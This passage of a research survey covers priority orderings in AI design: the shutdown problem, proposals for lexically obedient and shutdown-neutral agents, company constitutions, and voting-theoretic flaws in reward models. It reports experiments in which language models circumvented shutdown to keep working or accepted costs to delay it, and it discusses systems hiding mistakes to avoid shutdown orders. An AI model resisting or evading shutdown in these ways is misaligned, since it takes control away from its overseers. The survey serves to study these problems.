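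Because the limit applies to an average, a mixture of two options can beat both, which violates independence. Here, the half-and-half mixture does better than always being cautious, and always being bold isn't allowed. The right answer to one question can also depend on which other questions people ask, because a chatbot that gets more dangerous questions must keep the harm from each one lower to stay within the limit. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that lexical priority avoids both problems, since it violates only continuity.

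Lexical priority and a limit can lead to the same behavior. In another of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of a danger zone. Lexical priority and a limit of zero both send it around the zone. A fixed penalty lets it cut through a corner to save distance, and a limit above zero can too. If every path crossed the zone, a limit of zero would rule out all of them, while lexical priority would still pick the least dangerous one.

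Ji and colleagues found that training with images was highly unstable, so they added a bound to stabilize it. They report that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These gains show that the method can work, but because both measures rose, we can learn little from them about what the system does when it must sacrifice one for the other.

### The shutdown problem

A person's command to switch the system off is a natural candidate for strict priority. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Almost any goal could give an agent a reason to stay on, since it can't finish its work after a shutdown.

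*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses the most thorough experiment so far. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

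Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Much of it therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. Thorstad is also right that one task with nothing at stake can't show how a system would behave in a catastrophe. But the experiment does show that stating a priority in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

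### Giving the shutdown command lexical priority

Benavoli and colleagues treat each option as a pair of a task and a switch position. The system should never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one the person hasn't ordered. They assume that the value of the switch position doesn't depend on the task, as with an emergency stop, so an option's total value is the value of the position plus the value of the task. They prove that the system can meet both requirements only if the value of the position depends on what the person ordered.

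A simple design gives the system a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to be larger than anything the system could gain on its tasks by disobeying. Suppose the system is told to shut down, each task is worth up to 10 points, and the bonus is 25. If staying on would let the system finish two more tasks, it could gain at most 20 points, so it shuts down. If it could finish three more, it might gain 30 points and would then resist. For any finite bonus, a long enough list of tasks would be worth more.

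An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the system couldn't rank a good way of doing a task above a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a list of two numbers, with obedience first and the task's value second. The system then obeys no matter how many tasks are waiting, and uses the second number to choose between equally obedient options.

This argument for lexical priority depends on task values adding up without limit. If each task counts 10% less than the one before, tasks worth 10 points each never add up to more than 100, so a bonus of 101 for obedience always outweighs them. A designer who can cap the value of future work in this way can get the same obedience with a single numerical score, at least when the system is certain what its actions will do.

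Benavoli and colleagues would build the priority in, because a system may fail to learn it from examples. If the examples leave out what the person had ordered, the system learns whichever switch position people chose more often. It will then resist shutdown if most of the examples favour staying on.

Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown better suited to strict priority than a rule such as "do not kill", because the shutdown command is clear and its effects are fairly easy to predict. Taken literally, "do not kill" would stop a robot from ever driving to fetch coffee. But the shutdown proposal needs something to take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off. It also assumes that people make no errors in judging whether they want a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues support the proposal with proofs but have not tested it in experiments.

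The main gap in their model is that it takes the person's order as given, while a real system can influence which orders it gets. Obeying an order to stay on and obeying an order to shut down have the same first number, but a system that stays on can finish more tasks, so its second number is higher. A system that compared these two situations would prefer never to receive an order to shut down, and might hide a mistake that would lead to one. Obedience therefore solves only part of the shutdown problem, because the system must also not try to prevent the order.

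### Removing the preference about when shutdown comes

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. Theorems by Thornley and by Soares and colleagues imply that this is very hard to achieve with complete preferences. If the agent rates a short run and a long one as exactly equal, any slight improvement to the long one makes it prefer to stay on, as in the small-improvement argument. Thornley therefore proposes training the agent to have gaps in its preferences.

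A trajectory is, roughly, an agent's whole life up to its shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one is. Handfield and Rabinowicz count this radical incommensurability as a drawback in a theory of value, but a designer can build it into an agent on purpose.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Thornley argues that picking at random in this way does not imply that the agent will sometimes resist shutdown. A competent agent never treats any shutdown time as completely impossible, so allowing and resisting shutdown are gambles over the same possible times, with different probabilities.

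Thornley's next premise, Neutrality, is that an agent with no preference between shutdown times won't give anything up to make a later one more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spun a wheel to choose your flavour and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Thornley proves that Neutrality follows from the earlier premises.

Consider a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

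| Choice | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both times, so the agent always allows it. The main attraction of the proposal is that this result doesn't depend on the agent having good values. Thornley expects the agent to avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it.

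To train such an agent, a designer puts it in the same situation many times and lowers its reward whenever it repeats a shutdown time. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) tested this method on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to vary their shutdown times and to pursue their goals effectively whichever time they chose.

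Researchers have since trained four language models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, in a similar way. The models learned to choose much more randomly between shutdown times, and for each time they almost always chose the better work. A harder test was whether they would accept lower scores for their work to make an early shutdown less likely. In one example, a model is summarizing a legal case and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown. It can reduce this to 25% by writing a script, but its work will then score two points lower no matter when it is shut down. Its average score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5.

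A neutral agent would never write the script. The four models chose to write it in 86–98% of their answers after ordinary training and in 66–93% after the new training. When writing it raised the average score by less, the new training lowered the rates from 71–93% to 45–73%. The new training therefore made the models more neutral, but they remained far from fully neutral. The tests also used only short written scenarios. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could make such tests more realistic.

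### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent gives up too much useful work. Suppose an agent on a grid has two steps before shutdown, and can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand coins. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't count this as a loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible performance for the number of steps it chose. They acknowledge that this measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

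Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This is bad reasoning because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that the mistake depends on wanting to avoid the bad outcome, and a neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it isn't confused. But its user may care a lot whether it stays on. A neutral agent wouldn't spend a dollar to renew its server just to run longer, even in the middle of an important job, so someone else would have to renew it.

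Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify this drawback, because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares even moderately about people would take it seriously. An agent can sometimes disobey without being a grave danger to people, just as a dog can. Thornley intends neutrality as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out neither fully aligned nor reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The disagreement is mostly about how likely training is to fail that badly, and the experiments so far don't settle it.

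The guarantee covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up, so it doesn't prevent resistance when the agent would lose nothing by resisting. The researchers who trained the language models also accept that the guarantee doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents, although a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to do so secretly.

The two proposals also fail in different ways. An agent that gives obedience lexical priority will sacrifice anything else to help with its own shutdown, but it may try to avoid receiving the order. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid the order or to help carry it out, so its shutdown button must work without its cooperation. Benavoli and colleagues note that lexical priority and incomplete preferences can be combined, though they don't develop such a design for shutdown.

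### Priorities in companies' published rules

AI companies also publish documents that set out which considerations their models should put first. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Most of it covers factors that Claude should weigh together to reach an overall judgment. It also contains some "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, such as providing significant help to a bioweapons attack.

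This is a mixture of strict and weighed rules, and the strict ones differ from the lexical rankings of outcomes that philosophers discuss. A system that gave lexical priority to preventing bioweapons attacks would devote all its effort to making them slightly less likely, and would never help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. A rule against assisting an attack only removes some of the system's options, and the system can weigh the rest as usual. The rule still needs a threshold, which is set here by the word "significant". As with Huemer's two defendants, many requests that each fall below the threshold could together exceed it.

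According to The Decoder, Anthropic's previous constitution was essentially a list of separate principles. Anthropic now limits rigid rules to the hard constraints, because it thinks models handle new situations better if they understand the reasons for a rule. It also gives its reasons for the hard constraints and hopes Claude will agree with them.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data. Training on such data can teach a model an order of priority and make it more likely to put safety first, but unlike a lexicographic algorithm, it doesn't rule out exceptions.

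In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code that it intends to use to guide the development of its own models from 2027. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes it as a 37-page document meant to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. A code could support such control with a strict rule that a model must fail a task rather than get around a safeguard, which would give the safeguard lexical priority over the task. If the model only had to give the safeguard a lot of weight, an important enough task could still override it.

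The shutdown experiment is a reason not to assume that models will follow an order of priority correctly. Developers write the system prompt and usually intend its instructions to outrank the user's. But Benavoli and colleagues report that most of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

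A company can enforce an order more directly by placing a filter after the model. Ji and colleagues trained a second model to recognise harmful answers, so that the system could discard them and try again. Five rounds of filtering and retrying improved safety by 40.9% on average across the models they tested. The filter puts safety first, because an answer it classifies as harmful never reaches the user, however helpful it is. But the filter was right about only 85% of answers, so it will let through some harmful answers and block some harmless ones.

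## Combining the judgments of many people

Developers usually train AI systems on labels pooled from many people, and the pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is complete and transitive.

Suppose three people rank four harms, E1 to E4. E1 is two years of torture, E4 is an extremely long period of hangnail pain, and each harm is milder but much longer than the one before. Each person thinks two of the three steps from one harm to the next make things worse. At the remaining step, they think no harm after it can outweigh any harm before it. Person 1 puts this break after E1, Person 2 after E2 and Person 3 after E3.

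| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Second worst | E4 | E1 | E2 |
| Third worst | E3 | E4 | E1 |
| Least bad | E2 | E3 | E4 |

Two of the three people think E2 is worse than E1, two think E3 is worse than E2, and two think E4 is worse than E3. Yet all three think E1 is worse than E4. By majority vote, the group accepts every step of the spectrum argument and rejects its conclusion, although no member accepts every step.

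Hájek and Rabinowicz's example of Bach and the army band has the same structure, and they compare it to a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Condorcet's voters disagree in a way that makes the majority preferences form a circle, as they do here for E1, E2 and E3 alone. Adding E4 strengthens the paradox, because everyone agrees on the comparison that closes the circle. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a jury divided like this should conclude only that one option is "almost better" than the next. They also think a single person who feels torn may resemble such a jury.

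This pattern could also explain Temkin's polls, in which large majorities accepted a typical step but rejected the conclusion. If people have complete rankings with breaks at many different points, nearly everyone will accept any given step, and the group's judgments would form a circle even though no individual's preferences do.

Majority circles may be common when there are many options. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with only three raters, the chance of a circle approaches one as the number of replies grows. But a circle among a few mediocre replies does little harm if most people agree on which reply is best.

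### Ranking only where everyone agrees

The most cautious rule is to call one harm worse than another only if everyone does. This rule gives a transitive ranking and never overrules anybody, but in the example it ranks only E1 against E4 and leaves the other five pairs incomparable. With 100 harms and 99 people who each put the break at a different step, it ranks only one of the 4,950 pairs, even though 98 of the 99 people accept each step.

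The rule still gives some guidance. An AI system that had to choose among the four harms could rule out E1, because everyone prefers E4 to it, and could choose any of the others. The rule is less useful with thousands of raters, because one rater who disagrees or presses the wrong button can leave a pair unranked.

### Adding up utilities

Adding up utilities gives a complete ranking, but it requires a common scale. Suppose each person's worst harm scores 0 and the others score 1, 2 and 3. The totals are then 3 for E1, 4 for E2, 5 for E3 and 6 for E4. This ranking puts torture at the bottom, as everyone's comparison of E1 and E4 suggests, but goes against the majority at every step.

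These numbers depend on assuming that each person's scores are evenly spaced and that everyone cares equally. If Person 3 cared ten times as much as the others, the totals would be 21, 13, 5 and 33, and E3 would be the worst. People's choices between gambles could determine the spacing on each person's own scale, but not the size of one person's unit compared with another's.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and that the group finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever every member does. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

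### Harsanyi's theorem with gaps and priorities

In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) prove a version of the theorem that doesn't require completeness. They represent each person's preferences by a set of utility functions, and do the same for the group. Under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The group can leave more or fewer pairs unranked than its members do. For example, if every member has a complete ranking and the group includes every possible set of weights, the group ranks only the pairs on which everyone agrees.

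For example, Ann and Ben compare two driving plans. The first is one point safer and the second is eight points faster, so the first is better only if a point of safety is worth more than eight points of speed. Ann thinks it is worth between 2 and 10 points, and Ben thinks it is worth between 6 and 20, so neither can rank the plans. The theorem allows the group to use a single exchange rate between safety and speed that both accept, so the group could use 9 and rank the safer plan higher, or use 7 and rank the faster plan higher.

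In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) object to this freedom. They add a principle that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. Neither Ann nor Ben finds either plan at least as good as the other, so the group must leave the plans unranked. More generally, every combination of the members' utility functions must contribute to some utility function in the group's set. If all members have the same set, the two principles together require the group to have that set too.

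This seems to describe accurately what the group thinks. A developer who still needs the system to choose a plan should treat the exchange rate as the developer's own decision, not the raters'.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity as well. In one of their examples, a person can't rank a unit of fame against a unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. The person would also give up any amount of money for the smallest gain in either. McCarthy and colleagues keep transitivity and independence, and assume four conditions on how the group's ranking depends on its members' rankings. These imply, for example, that if one member can't compare two outcomes and everyone else finds them equally good, the group can't compare them either. For a finite group, the group's ranking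 is then still given by a sum of the members' utilities, but each utility may be a table of numbers instead of a single number.

Adding utilities of this kind can give one person enormous influence. Suppose Cleo gives her privacy absolute priority over convenience, while a million other people care only about convenience. If the group's list puts Cleo's privacy first, a change that slightly reduces it and helps everyone else might total (−0.001, 1,000,000). This ranks below no change, (0, 0), however many people benefit.

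The group could instead put Cleo's privacy on the same level as other people's convenience, so that enough convenience outweighs it. But Cleo's own convenience has to rank below her privacy, so it would then rank below everyone else's convenience and could only break ties. A complete group ranking that respects Cleo's priorities must therefore either let her privacy override everyone else's convenience or use her convenience only to break ties.

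Neither result is attractive, and the first gives people a reason to exaggerate. Baron and Leshner found that many people stop calling a value absolute once they think of counterexamples. A developer should therefore carefully test claims that a value is absolute before giving them this much power.

### What a reward model does with pooled labels

A standard reward model also combines people's judgments, though developers rarely describe it as a voting system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to AI training. One basic result is that if each reply can have any score and the data are unlimited, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks replies by how often people prefer them to another reply chosen at random. This is the same ranking that a voting rule called the Borda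 count produces.

In the example with four harms, the Borda count gives the same order as adding up the scores from 0 to 3. A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair would therefore rank E1 worst, then E2, E3 and E4. It would predict that about 59% of people prefer the later harm at each step, but only a third do. The reward model hides the circle in the group's preferences and produces an order that nobody in the group holds.

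The Borda count can also fail to choose a reply that most people rank first. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70%, because it beats C every time. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score.

C might be B with a spelling mistake. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so adding a slightly worse copy of B is enough to put B ahead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others. Its guarantee assumes that people split almost evenly between nearly identical replies, but they may not when one contains a mistake that everyone notices.

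B could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last while 40% rank A last. That depends on how strongly people feel, which the labels don't record. Halpern and colleagues report a limit on how well any method can do without this information. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the average utility of its chosen replies is about η/2 times lower than the best possible. Nash learning achieves this limit, while the worst-case factor for Bradley–Terry fitting is at least about η.

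### Overruling a unanimous judgment

A reward model can rank a reply above one that everyone prefers, which the Borda count never does. In practice, a reward model's scores can't be set independently, because they are all calculated from features of the replies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results, and tests them against two conditions. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, it gets a higher score. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority verdicts form a ranking that the model could produce, the model produces it.

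Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both conditions, even when it has every rater's complete ranking. So can a wide class of similar methods. A simplified version of their construction uses four replies:

| Reply | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of raters want long, accurate replies and value a point of accuracy as much as 300 words. The other 40% care only about keeping replies short. Everyone prefers D to C, the first group because D is slightly more accurate and the second because it is slightly shorter. But the weights that best fit everyone's judgments together are about 0.19 for length and 0.13 for accuracy, so C scores higher than D.

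This happens because the same two weights have to account for every comparison. The large differences between A or B and C or D mostly determine the weights, and the tiny difference between C and D has little effect. In a real system, the same fault could favour slightly longer replies that nobody prefers.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. One reply can then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. Using a more flexible formula, a polynomial, doesn't remove the problem. The paper also proves that the violations disappear in the limit if the training examples cover the space of possible replies evenly. This is encouraging, because developers could improve coverage without changing the training method. But the replies language models generate tend to cluster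 around a few kinds of answer, so covering the space evenly would take deliberate effort.

### When training still finds the majority's choice

Xiao and colleagues argue that reward models work well in practice, despite breaking such basic conditions, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each pair's result is then 100 to 0, so a reply's Borda count depends only on how many other replies it beat. A reply that beat all the others therefore gets the highest score. Like the Borda count result, this assumes that the model can give each reply any score.

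The guarantee applies to the labels that developers collect, which may differ from what most people think. In the example where 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C, if a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, the data don't show that A is the majority's choice, and the reward model can't be expected to find it.

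Developers who collect several labels for each pair of replies can replace them with the majority's choice before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The model then ranks replies by how many others they beat, as in Copeland's voting rule. In the example with four harms, E3 and E4 each beat two others and E1 and E2 each beat one, so E3 and E4 tie for first, and E1 and E2 tie below them. If one reply beats every other, this method always ranks it first. But it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so it discards evidence about how divided people are.

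Ge and colleagues prove that when the model has to add up weighted features, any method that uses only majority verdicts will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They propose filling the ranking from the top. At each position, their method chooses the reply with the most majority wins among those the model can place there without overruling a unanimous preference. This satisfies both of their conditions, but they present it as a theoretical contribution and don't claim that it trains better systems.

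### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Recent work gives developers more control over how they combine labels. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the formula that penalises a reward model's errors can make training follow different voting rules. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method that violates Ge and colleagues' two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting. The method also works with incomplete rankings and with majority preferences that form a cycle.

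Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to choosing a single winner. If 50.1% of people prefer one reply to another, standard training and Nash learning both lead a system to give that reply every time, unless a penalty keeps it close to the original model. A tiny shift in opinion would make it always give the other reply. Kim and colleagues want the system to give each group's favourite reply with a probability that reflects the group's size. They can't recover the exact sizes from pairwise comparisons, because different populations can produce the same percentages, so they estimate which sizes are possible.

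Giving replies in proportion to the share of raters who favour them suits matters of taste, such as film recommendations, better than questions of safety. If 2% of raters favoured dangerous medical advice, a system that matched their share exactly would give that advice 2% of the time. A developer could first exclude dangerous replies and then divide the rest in proportion, but that would give safety lexical priority over fairness between groups.

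### Disagreement or shared incomparability

When raters' labels split 50–50 between two replies, a reward model gives the replies roughly equal scores, whether the raters disagree, find the replies equally good or can't rank them. What the system should do depends on the reason for the split. If half of the raters strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other, either reply disappoints half of them, so the developer might offer both or let users choose. If all the raters find the replies incomparable, the system can give either without overruling anyone.

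A compromise is also more attractive when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both replies average 2, but a rule that multiplies utilities to protect those who do worst ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

With only one label from each rater, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the mix of preferences, under mild assumptions. The developer must record which labels came from the same person. These results assume that every rater has a complete ranking, so detecting incomparability requires further questions.

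One method is to show each rater the same pair again on another day, and then to show it with a slight improvement to X. If people with no preference choose at random and nobody makes mistakes, the three cases give different results:

| Raters' view of X and Y | Give the same answer twice | Choose the improved X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Half prefer X, half prefer Y | 100% | about 50% |
| All find them equally good | 50% | 100% |
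| All find them incomparable | 50% | about 50% |

The improvement has to be large enough for raters to notice but too small to change a firm preference.

Real raters will produce less tidy results, since someone who can't rank X and Y may still pick X every time out of habit. Developers should therefore let raters answer "equally good" or "can't compare" as well. To limit the extra work, they could offer these options only in a second round, for pairs on which the first labels split almost evenly.
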